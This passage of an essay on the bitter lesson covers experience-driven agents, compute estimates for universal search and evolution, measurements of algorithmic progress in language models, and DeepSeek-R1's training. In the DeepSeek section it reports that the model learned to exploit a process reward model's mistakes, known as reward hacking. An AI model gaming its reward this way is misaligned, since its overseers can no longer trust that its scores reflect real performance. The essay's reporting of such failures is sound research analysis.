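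Silver and Sutton's proposed agents would learn continuously over months or years, act through computers and laboratory equipment, and receive rewards based on the consequences of their actions. If an agent proposes a cake recipe and an expert scores it without baking the cake, the agent can never discover a good cake that the expert would have rejected. The agent can discover such a cake if somebody bakes it and reports how it tastes. Silver and Sutton count feedback like the taster's report as part of the agent's experience, so they don't propose to remove people entirely.

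People would still influence what the agent pursues. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would turn this into a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the user was unhappy with the results, the network would adjust the combination. A little human guidance could then direct a great deal of independent learning. Deniz, in *Experience Is More Than Reward*, objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. More experience won't settle these questions about how to measure success unless somebody has already decided what the agent should learn from it.

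The best evidence in the essay is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. It started with about 100,000 proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated about a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But it did start with human proofs, and few subjects have anything as reliable as a proof checker. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems did well in simulators with precise rewards but did not extend to open-ended problems.

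Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." They expect the agent to learn "in a world built to teach it", which somebody will have to build. Sutton founded Oak Lab, a move Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In 2025 he and Silver had written that existing technology was a good enough foundation if researchers chose the right algorithms, but he now seems less satisfied with it. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as saying that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas".

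### Human text as a starting point

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel granted much of Sutton's case. Most of the compute used on a language model goes to running it for users, and the model learns nothing from that. Even when it learns by reinforcement, it trains on tasks that people built. It also learns very slowly this way, because an attempt tens of thousands of tokens long may show only whether the final answer was right, which is about one bit of information.

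But Patel thinks imitation and reinforcement learning work well together. A system can't learn from success until it sometimes succeeds, and imitating people is a way to get there. A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a problem has one acceptable answer, 20 tokens long. A model that picks tokens at random will find it with probability

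50,000⁻²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹⁴

and so will never receive a reward to learn from. If training on human text raises the probability to one in a thousand, a few thousand attempts will produce several successes, and reinforcement learning can make them more common. Real problems usually have many acceptable answers, so the true odds are better than this, but for a long proof or program they are still hopeless.

AlphaZero avoided this problem because even when two beginners play chess badly, one of them sometimes wins. It therefore got useful results from the start, and its opponent improved at the same rate as it did. By contrast, a thousand bad attempts to prove a difficult theorem would all fail, so they would provide no similar feedback.

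Patel had put a version of this argument to Sutton in the interview. Sutton answered that in every case of the bitter lesson, people could have started with human knowledge and then used the scalable methods. He agreed there was no reason this had to turn out badly. But he said it always had, and he guessed that the cause was again researchers' attachment to their first approach. AlphaGo is at least a partial counterexample, since it succeeded with human games and DeepMind still dropped them the next year. Patel thinks human data does no harm at large scale but no longer helps much.

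Silver and Patel both compare human data to fossil fuel but draw different conclusions. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that Silver considers human data a remarkable shortcut and compares systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. Patel, who takes the comparison from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, points out that nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He too thinks systems that start with no human knowledge will probably win eventually, but he doesn't expect them to come first and thinks language models may help to build them.

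Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks reduces the need for human answers, but people still have to supply the problems and the checks. Rogers cites Sutskever's view that this stage currently takes more knowledge engineering than the original training on text. Simulated tasks also have limits. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his co-founder, argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. The same source says they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

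Others question whether human data is running out. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, estimates that leading models learn from 100 to 200 terabytes, while the world has digitised about 180 zettabytes, roughly a billion times as much. He wants ways for hospitals, companies and research institutes to let models learn from their records without giving up control of them. The ratio exaggerates what this would add, since much of that data is presumably video, machine logs and copies. But private records could delay reaching the limit that Silver and Sutton describe.

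### The cost of trying every program

The most extreme way to do without human knowledge is universal search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973. It applies to any problem whose answers a computer can check. The method runs every possible program, giving each a share of the available time that depends only on its length. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long gets a share of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), so each extra bit halves the share. Levin encoded the programs so that none is the beginning of another, so the shares never add up to more than the whole.

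If *p* needs *t*(*p*) steps to produce a correct answer and check it, the search will finish after at most about

2^ℓ(*p*) × *t*(*p*)

steps. In one sense no method can do much better. For any program that solves a whole class of problems, universal search is slower by at most a constant factor, which doesn't grow as the problems get larger. Theorists often ignore constant factors, but this one is enormous. A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters long, and finding it multiplies the running time by 2^1000, or about 10^301.

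When a search tries every possible program, more compute barely increases the length of program it can find. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI put the largest training run for which it had an estimate at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 2⁸⁹. Even if every program took a single operation to run, that much compute would find a program of only 89 bits, or about 11 characters. Five times as much compute would add just over two bits. Sutton hopes that the core of a mind will fit into five pages of code. If those pages hold 10,000 characters, and each character takes two bits after compression, finding the program this way would take about 10^6,000 times as long as running it.

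Universal search contains no domain knowledge, works on any problem whose solutions can be checked, and always improves with more compute. It fits the usual description of a general method, but it is impractical. Knowledge makes it practical by shortening the right program. If the programming language already has a command for multiplying matrices, every program that uses matrices is some bits shorter, and each bit removed halves the search. A language model has much the same effect. If it gives an answer probability *q*, finding that answer takes about 1/*q* attempts, as though the answer were log₂(1/*q*) bits long. In the example of the 20-token answer, learning from human text reduced that length from 312 bits to 10.

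### The cost of repeating evolution

Universal search is wasteful partly because it gives a program that nearly works no more time than one that does nothing. Evolution does better because an animal with slightly better genes tends to leave more offspring. The human genome holds around six billion bits, far too many to find by blind search, but evolution produced it. The computation evolution used is therefore a more sensible guide to how much computation it would take to learn everything from scratch.

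Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of the neural computation performed during evolution in 2020. She multiplied the time since animals first had neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation of all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, to get about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Trask suggests that the total may exceed 10⁵⁰ operations, counting the neural activity of every organism that contributed to human evolution.

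Trask gives no derivation for that number, and it looks too high for what he wants to count. He mentions 4.5 billion years of evolution and about 10³⁰ living organisms, which multiply to 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ seconds of life. At that scale, 10⁵⁰ operations would mean about 700 a second for every organism, but nearly all organisms are microbes, which have no neurons. Cotra's figure is the better estimate of neural computation, although it multiplies two rough guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

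The largest training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, the number of years until one of them reached *C* operations would be

log(*C* / (5 × 10²⁶)) / log 5

which is about 20 for Cotra's estimate and 33 for Trask's. The table also shows how long it would take if compute only doubled every two years, as under Moore's law.

| What the computation would repeat | Operations | Years at fivefold growth a year | Years at doubling every two years |
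|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 20 | 95 |
| Evolution (Trask) | 10⁵⁰ | 33 | 155 |
| Universal search for a 1,000-bit program | 10³⁰¹ | 392 | 1,800 |

If somebody has already done a training run ten times larger than Epoch's figure, the times in the first column fall by less than a year and a half. The growth rate matters much more, and fivefold growth can't last for 20 years without extraordinary improvements in hardware. Current AI chips do about 10¹² operations per joule. At that efficiency, the 10⁴¹ operations needed to repeat evolution would take 10²⁹ joules. The world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so that is about 170 million years of its current energy use.

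These estimates also leave out the environment. Cotra counts the computation inside nervous systems, but evolution also needed bodies, food, weather and predators. Anyone who repeated the process on a computer would have to simulate them, and the computation required depends on how much detail matters. A simple game world might add almost nothing, while a realistic simulation of moving water or body chemistry could take far more computation than the animals' brains. An agent could learn in the real world instead, but it would have to wait for things to happen. Silver and Sutton observe that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can finish overnight, and they think such delays may naturally slow AI that improves itself.

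Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that any observers will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if it evolves on almost no others. If it evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, the expected computation needed to repeat the process is a million times higher, which adds nearly nine years at fivefold annual growth. On the other hand, evolution was not directed at intelligence. Most of the neural activity in Cotra's estimate went to keeping very simple animals alive. Engineers who selected directly for intelligence might need far less computation, though nobody knows how much less.

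Sutton wants people to design the learning algorithm and leave only the learning to the agent, so Trask is unfair to describe his position as a proposal to "re-run evolution from scratch". Sutton's approach could take much less compute than that. A common rough estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain does something like 10²⁴ FLOP by age thirty, which is 500 times less than the largest training run in Epoch's data.

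Trask makes a better point when he says that modern physicists don't re-derive calculus. A person working alone from scratch would learn very little physics in thirty years, yet Huang and Lin hope that Silver's system will rediscover language, mathematics and science for itself. About a hundred billion people have ever lived. If each had used 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime, all human knowledge would have taken at most 10³⁵ FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a single run could reach that in about 12 years. Sutton expects digital agents to need less, because one can copy what another has learned, whereas every child has to start again.

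All these lower figures assume a learning algorithm about as good as the one in an infant's brain. Evolution may have used 10⁴¹ FLOP to find that algorithm, and Sutton hopes researchers can find one as good by thinking.

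## How much of the measured progress came from compute, and how much from new methods?

New methods have reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance, probably by a factor of a thousand or more over about a decade. But the most valuable methods save proportionally more in larger training runs, so most of the saving would not have appeared if compute had stayed the same. Nobody can therefore say exactly how much of the progress came from methods and how much from compute.

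### Measuring a method in compute

Researchers usually measure a new method's value by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match the old method's performance. A network design that reaches the same result with half the compute has a gain of two.

For a language model, performance usually means loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Some loss is unavoidable, because people do not write predictably. The rest, the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of the compute *C* that goes into training. Suppose it is

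*a* *C*^(−α) for the old method and *b* *C*^(−β) for the new one,

so that a larger exponent means faster improvement. To match what the old method achieves with *C*, the new method needs an amount *C*′ for which *b* *C*′^(−β) = *a* *C*^(−α). Solving for *C*′ gives the gain:

*C* / *C*′ = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, its gain grows with compute, so the improvement is scale-dependent. With α/β = 0.8, for example, the gain grows as *C*^0.2, which is a hundredfold increase over ten orders of magnitude of compute. The two curves can also cross, so a method that does better in a large training run may do worse in a small test.

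Sutton's claim about hand-built knowledge is an extreme case. If the old method stops improving, no amount of compute will let it match the new one, so the new method's gain, measured in compute, is infinite.

### Fitting a trend to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose performance on a few standard collections of text was known. They then fitted a formula in which loss depends on the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*, but each counts for more with every passing year *Y*:

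*N*_effective = *N* × e^(*g*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*_effective = *D* × e^(*h*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

The growth rates *g* and *h* represent better methods. In effect, they measure whatever improvement larger models and more data don't explain.

On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Compute grew roughly a millionfold over the same years, so it accounts for a little under two-thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

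Ho and colleagues also used the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide credit for the improvement in the models' predictions. It averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. They attribute 60–95% of the gains to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better algorithms. The algorithms' share was about 41% between a recurrent network of 2012 and a better one of 2016, but only 19% between the 2012 network and OpenAI's GPT-3. Algorithms didn't seem to improve more slowly, so Ho and colleagues think their share most likely fell because companies began to increase compute much faster.

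The researchers call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, and no two models in their data differ in efficiency by even 10,000-fold. Their formula also treats each year's methods as about equally valuable at every scale, although they knew of methods for which this was false. Epoch AI, where several of them worked, says in its summary that better algorithms and larger budgets arrived together, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

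Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains that the result could be distorted because companies choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If companies with the best algorithms build leading models with modest amounts of data while weaker competitors use far more, extra data will seem to help very little, and the formula will credit the passing years with progress that came from data. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, the formula will give data too much credit. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could look like 16.5% or 93%, depending on which pattern held.

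Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04, which suggests that they overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, and the full correction seems too large, because a rate nine times lower would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, less than direct experiments find for the Transformer alone.

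The result also depends on the performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%. One would expect this difference if newer methods help the largest and best systems most.

### Rebuilding the gains by experiment

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which methods accounted for the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, training a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters with one modern component replaced by an older one. Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) gave a 1.17-fold gain. The way the learning rate changes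 during training hardly mattered. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it.

These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four of the newer components predicted a combined gain of 3.55-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues removed all four, the difference was only 1.33-fold. Multiplying published improvements together can therefore greatly exaggerate their combined effect.

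The tested changes, including the switch from older networks to the Transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and one further change to the network kept the total below a hundredfold, leaving most of the supposed 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of it when they varied the scale. Before the Transformer, the leading language models used LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. With these exponents, the formula above gives a Transformer gain that grows as *C*^0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's compute, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in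 *C*. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at a loss of 2.5. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77-fold.

Transformers with older components improved with compute at almost the same rate as modern Transformers, so the later refinements helped large models about as much as small ones. Switching to the Transformer itself helped more as models grew.

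The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model, but their experiments were too small to reveal the problem with this rule. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule but did not test it. Their formula gives about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP they use for 2023, and 18-fold at 10²⁴.

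The table shows how they rebuild the total for 2023. Because the gains multiply, each one's share depends on its logarithm.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to the early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they include | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

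So two changes account for 88% of the gain on a log scale. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data or many small innovations might explain the rest.

The same methods would have achieved much less at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues think the total gain from these methods could be as little as 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, while Moore's law alone gives 32-fold in ten years. If so, a university laboratory with a few chips gained less from a decade of new algorithms than from better hardware.

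These findings also explain how the earlier estimate could show steady progress when few new methods appeared. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, gives an example. Suppose everyone switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing except the size of the models. If the Transformer's gain is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a fit like Ho and colleagues' will show an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or about 39% a year.

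Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. But they assumed that it lowers reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale. Their formula could therefore capture little of any advantage that grows with compute, and they could easily have attributed that growth to the passage of time.

### How reliable is the reconstruction?

The total of 3,360-fold is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from small models. None had more than about 30 million parameters, and the largest training runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred thousand times less than the 2023 budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate. When they change the gap between the two exponents by 25% but keep the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder version of the test gives a range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

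Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion that a few changes dominate is more stable than their estimate of the total. Their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure, but the scale-dependent share was still close to 90%. Their research group, MIT FutureTech, had earlier put that share at 91% for the larger compute budgets of 2025.

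The comparison might be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They admit that thorough tuning at every size might give LSTMs a better exponent. But they also trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers probably have a larger advantage on long texts. These errors would push the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

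Other evidence suggests that small improvements can add up to more than this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of this came from the switch from LSTMs. Training time includes savings that a count of operations misses, such as those from code that keeps the chips busier. But a 700-fold improvement in seven years on one small, fixed target is hard to reconcile with the idea that methods have improved little since the Transformer.

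The February post breaks down a similar comparison, in which the cost of matching GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge fell 600-fold in seven years. Its author guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold, software better suited to the hardware 2.5-fold, and better training data 8-fold. The author claims no expertise, and these figures are only guesses that multiply to the right total. Still, data plausibly matters a great deal. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and its modern equivalent from a carefully selected collection of educational text. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

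All of these experiments measure training on text, usually by the loss alone. They leave out the reinforcement learning that now produces much of a model's skill at mathematics and programming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to estimate algorithmic progress from scores on tests of ability. Its estimates for models with the same compute ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its measure of capability, and it had too little data to tell whether the gains depended on scale.

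*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, argues that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale. One reason is Patel's point that a model needs some early successes to learn from. Another is that small models seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought acknowledges that no conclusive measurements exist.

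### Which other methods gain from scale?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues divided innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help mostly when there is a lot of compute. They put the Transformer in the second group and estimated from published results that it improved compute efficiency 20- to 50-fold. The lower figure comes from machine translation, where a Transformer matched the best earlier system with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The methods they considered useful at any scale had much smaller gains, such as 1.7-fold for a newer way of encoding position.

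They then tested several methods on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two methods they had classed as compute-dependent made the smaller model worse. One was sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. Its gain was 0.52 in the smaller model, which means it nearly doubled the compute needed, and 0.96 in the larger one. This fits their prediction, though neither method beat the ordinary Transformer at either size.

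The results for the other group fit less well. Three methods that should have helped equally at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results suggest that some gains shrink with scale. As another example, Forethought mentions research on data filtering, which found that removing poor text from the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best to keep everything.

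Josephson (2025) discusses his work with Sanderson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and thinks compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He doesn't show the calculation, and the percentage depends on how one counts. Multiplying the middle of the team's estimates gives about 1,900-fold for the compute-dependent methods (the Transformer, sparse attention and mixture-of-experts) and 2.8-fold for the two other methods with a measured gain. The compute-dependent share is then about 88% on a logarithmic scale, although multiplying separate gains probably exaggerates both totals.

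Mixture-of-experts is the most important method whose classification has changed. A dense network uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts network has many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters without doing more calculation per token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from this, based on earlier studies.

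Other evidence suggests that the gain grows with scale. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, found that the advantage over dense networks widens as the model and the training budget increase. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), based on more than 300 trained models, found that the gain rises as a power of compute. It predicted from this trend that a model with 17.5 billion parameters would show a gain of over 7-fold, and training the model confirmed the prediction, which is more convincing than extrapolation alone.

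The size of the effect is less clear. According to Forethought, *Towards Greater Leverage* implies a gain of about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, while Krajewski and colleagues' results imply 20-fold with a hundred times less compute. Researchers in 2022 had reached the opposite conclusion, that the benefit of adding experts diminished as models grew, according to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026). But they had kept the dataset fixed, which may be why larger models gained less. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for caution, because under some conditions adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law rather than the exponent.

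If the benefit of mixture-of-experts does grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues' main conclusion becomes stronger. Even with their estimate of a twofold gain, counting mixture-of-experts as scale-dependent would raise the scale-dependent share of the log gain from 88% to about 97%.

### Dividing the credit

The same data support two different accounts. In the first, a few ideas mattered a great deal. LSTMs were also general methods that improved with compute, but by Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a developer who kept using them and the Kaplan rule would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute to match a good 2023 model. The February post is roughly in line with this account. It attributes most of the progress in learning algorithms to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and its guess is that everything else since 2018 contributed about a tenfold improvement.

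In the other account, most of the progress came from compute. The Transformer's advantage was less than tenfold at the smallest scale compared, and it reached several hundredfold only because companies kept building larger models. Gundlach and colleagues support both accounts. They suggest that growing compute may explain most of what looked like a steady flow of new algorithms, but also that future progress may depend on discovering fundamentally new architectures.

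A simplified example shows why we can't use the data to decide between them. Suppose compute grows a millionfold, and a new method's gain rises from 10 at the old level of compute to 1,000 at the new one. Gundlach and colleagues' fits for the early Transformer imply that its gain grew by about this much. For each result, the table gives the compute the old method would need to match it.

| | Original compute | A million times more compute |
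|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 10⁶ |
| New method | 10 | 10⁹ |

The total improvement is nine orders of magnitude. If people increase compute first and then adopt the new method, compute seems to contribute six orders of magnitude and the method three. If they adopt the method first, it seems to contribute one and compute eight. The Shapley value averages these two results, crediting the method with two and compute with seven. Each calculation is correct, but the results differ because two of the nine orders of magnitude appear only with both more compute and the new method. Splitting those two equally is a reasonable convention, but the data don't determine how to divide them.

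If a method gave the same gain at every scale, the order in which compute and methods improved would not affect each one's share of the progress, provided that progress was measured on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, the total can't be split into shares because the two gains multiply, just as a rectangle's area can't be split between its length and its width. In Ho and colleagues' figures, new methods multiplied the effect of a millionfold increase in compute by 22,000. Removing either gain would eliminate more than 99.99% of the resulting effective compute.

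It is easier to estimate how much longer the same progress would have taken without the new methods. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so making up a 1,300-fold disadvantage with more compute would have taken about five more years, if companies could have afforded it. By then, anyone using Transformers would have moved further ahead.

Another question is how much progress would have happened if compute had stopped growing. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' work, whose figures were higher than the current ones, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 along the path of growing compute with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so there would have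 been little progress afterwards.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a still stronger form of dependence. Capability is usually assumed to equal *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. In their alternative, it equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better algorithms help only up to the level that compute can support. If compute stops growing, capability can never exceed *T*², however much automated researchers improve the algorithms. They offer this as an extreme case, and it shows how wrong a forecast could be if it assumed that algorithms would keep improving at the historical rate with a fixed supply of chips.

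But the estimates for constant compute may also be too low. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, researchers had little reason to look for methods suited to small training runs while budgets were growing several-fold a year. If compute had stopped growing, they might have put their effort into getting more out of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The 155-fold figure measures how well methods from a period of rapid growth work at a fixed scale, and researchers could have achieved much more if they had been aiming for that scale all along.

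## Does the lesson say which general method to scale?

The bitter lesson gives researchers a reason to drop methods that stop improving as compute grows, but it doesn't rank the many methods that keep improving, so researchers still have to choose among them. Sometimes the winning method was already one of the options they were comparing, and they only had to pick it and scale it. At other times they first had to change what they were building or what counted as success.

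### What the lesson rules out

Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily". He doesn't say what a program should search through, what it should learn from or how to divide compute between the two. In 2019 a company that fully accepted his argument could have spent its money on self-play in increasingly complex games, on simulated robots or on predicting text. All of these improve with compute, and self-play was the closest to his examples.

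Sutton's word "ultimately" might seem to supply a ranking. If each method's reducible loss falls as a power of compute, the method with the largest exponent wins in the end. But the end can be a long way off. Suppose two methods have exponents of 0.05 and 0.10, and the one that improves faster starts with three times as much reducible loss. It catches up once compute has grown by a factor of

3^(1/(0.10 − 0.05)) = 3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁹

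That takes almost sixteen years at the recent growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. Researchers would also have to know the exponents in advance, and small experiments measure them badly, as Gundlach and colleagues' wide range of estimates shows.

### A test for conceptual discovery

A conceptual discovery is an idea about what to build or optimise that was not on the list of options being compared. One way to test whether a winning method required such a discovery is to check whether the people or programs making the choice already had it on their list. Enough trials of the listed options would have found a method that was already there, but not one that required somebody to first change what they were building or optimising. Stockfish's developers could have tested millions of settings for their hand-written evaluation without ever arriving at a neural network.

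The obvious weakness of this test is that it depends on whose list one uses. Universal search has every possible program on its list, so by that standard nobody has ever discovered anything. A more sensible standard is how much compute a search needs to reach an option. If a search picks a certain option with probability *q* on each trial, and each trial takes *c* FLOP, it will use about *c*/*q* FLOP before it tries that option. With 10²¹ FLOP per trial and 10²⁵ FLOP in total, it can run 10,000 trials. An option with a one-in-a-million chance per trial is then effectively off the list, even if the search could in principle reach it. Discovery is therefore a matter of degree, and a good idea makes a valuable option much more likely to be tried.

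*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly distinguishes doing the same thing more efficiently from "trying to do something different instead". Its author leans towards the view that people soon get close to the best they can do with a given approach, data and hardware, but considers the history of language models only weak evidence for it. If the view is right, selection soon stops producing gains and further progress needs a change of approach.

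### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one approach that worked and two that failed, and all three are natural ways to apply search and learning.

The successful approach was reinforcement learning on final answers. DeepSeek took a language model that had already learned from text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For each problem the model produced 16 answers, and a simple program checked whether each was correct and in the right format. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each answer's reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of the group:

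*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

If only correctness counts and four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely. Nobody scores the reasoning that led to the answers. After about 5.3 million answers, the model's accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. It had also begun to write at greater length, check its work and try alternatives without being shown how. DeepSeek called this version R1-Zero. The finished R1 had further training, partly on examples written in a more readable style.

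One of the failed approaches was the process reward model, a second network that scores each step of the reasoning. It had looked promising in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), where OpenAI researchers generated many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick the best. The chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time when the reward model was trained on labels for individual steps, and 72.4% when it was trained only on final answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the step labels took a lot of human labour. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. The language model also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

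The other failure was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepSeek borrowed from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, while a language model chooses among about 128,000 tokens at every step. Ten steps give roughly 10¹⁵ sequences in chess and 10⁵¹ in text. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train a network to judge partial answers, so the model could not keep improving through its own search as AlphaZero had.

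The bitter lesson gave some guidance. Human labels on reasoning steps are the kind of help Sutton warns about, and DeepSeek left out the usual training on human solutions because it suspected human reasoning patterns would limit the model. But someone judging by the lesson's own examples would have chosen to scale tree search, the method with the best record in them.

By the test, R1 was mostly a case of selection. Researchers had been training models on the models' own successful solutions since at least 2022, and several had compared rewards for final answers with rewards for steps. DeepSeek's contribution was to remove a stage and run the rest at large scale, directly on the base model. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks this training mainly promotes answers that the base model already ranked among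 its more likely guesses. If he is right, much of R1's ability was already in the base model.

Even so, DeepSeek could easily have chosen the wrong method. The same reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gains on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and DeepSeek saw large gains only after switching to models with 32 billion or more. DeepSeek says its failures with tree search and step-by-step rewards came in "the early stages" of the project, but doesn't give the model sizes. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's path, dates the failures no more precisely. DeepSeek may therefore have tested both approaches on models too small for even the method that later succeeded. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't show that these approaches can't work.

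### What became of the failed approaches

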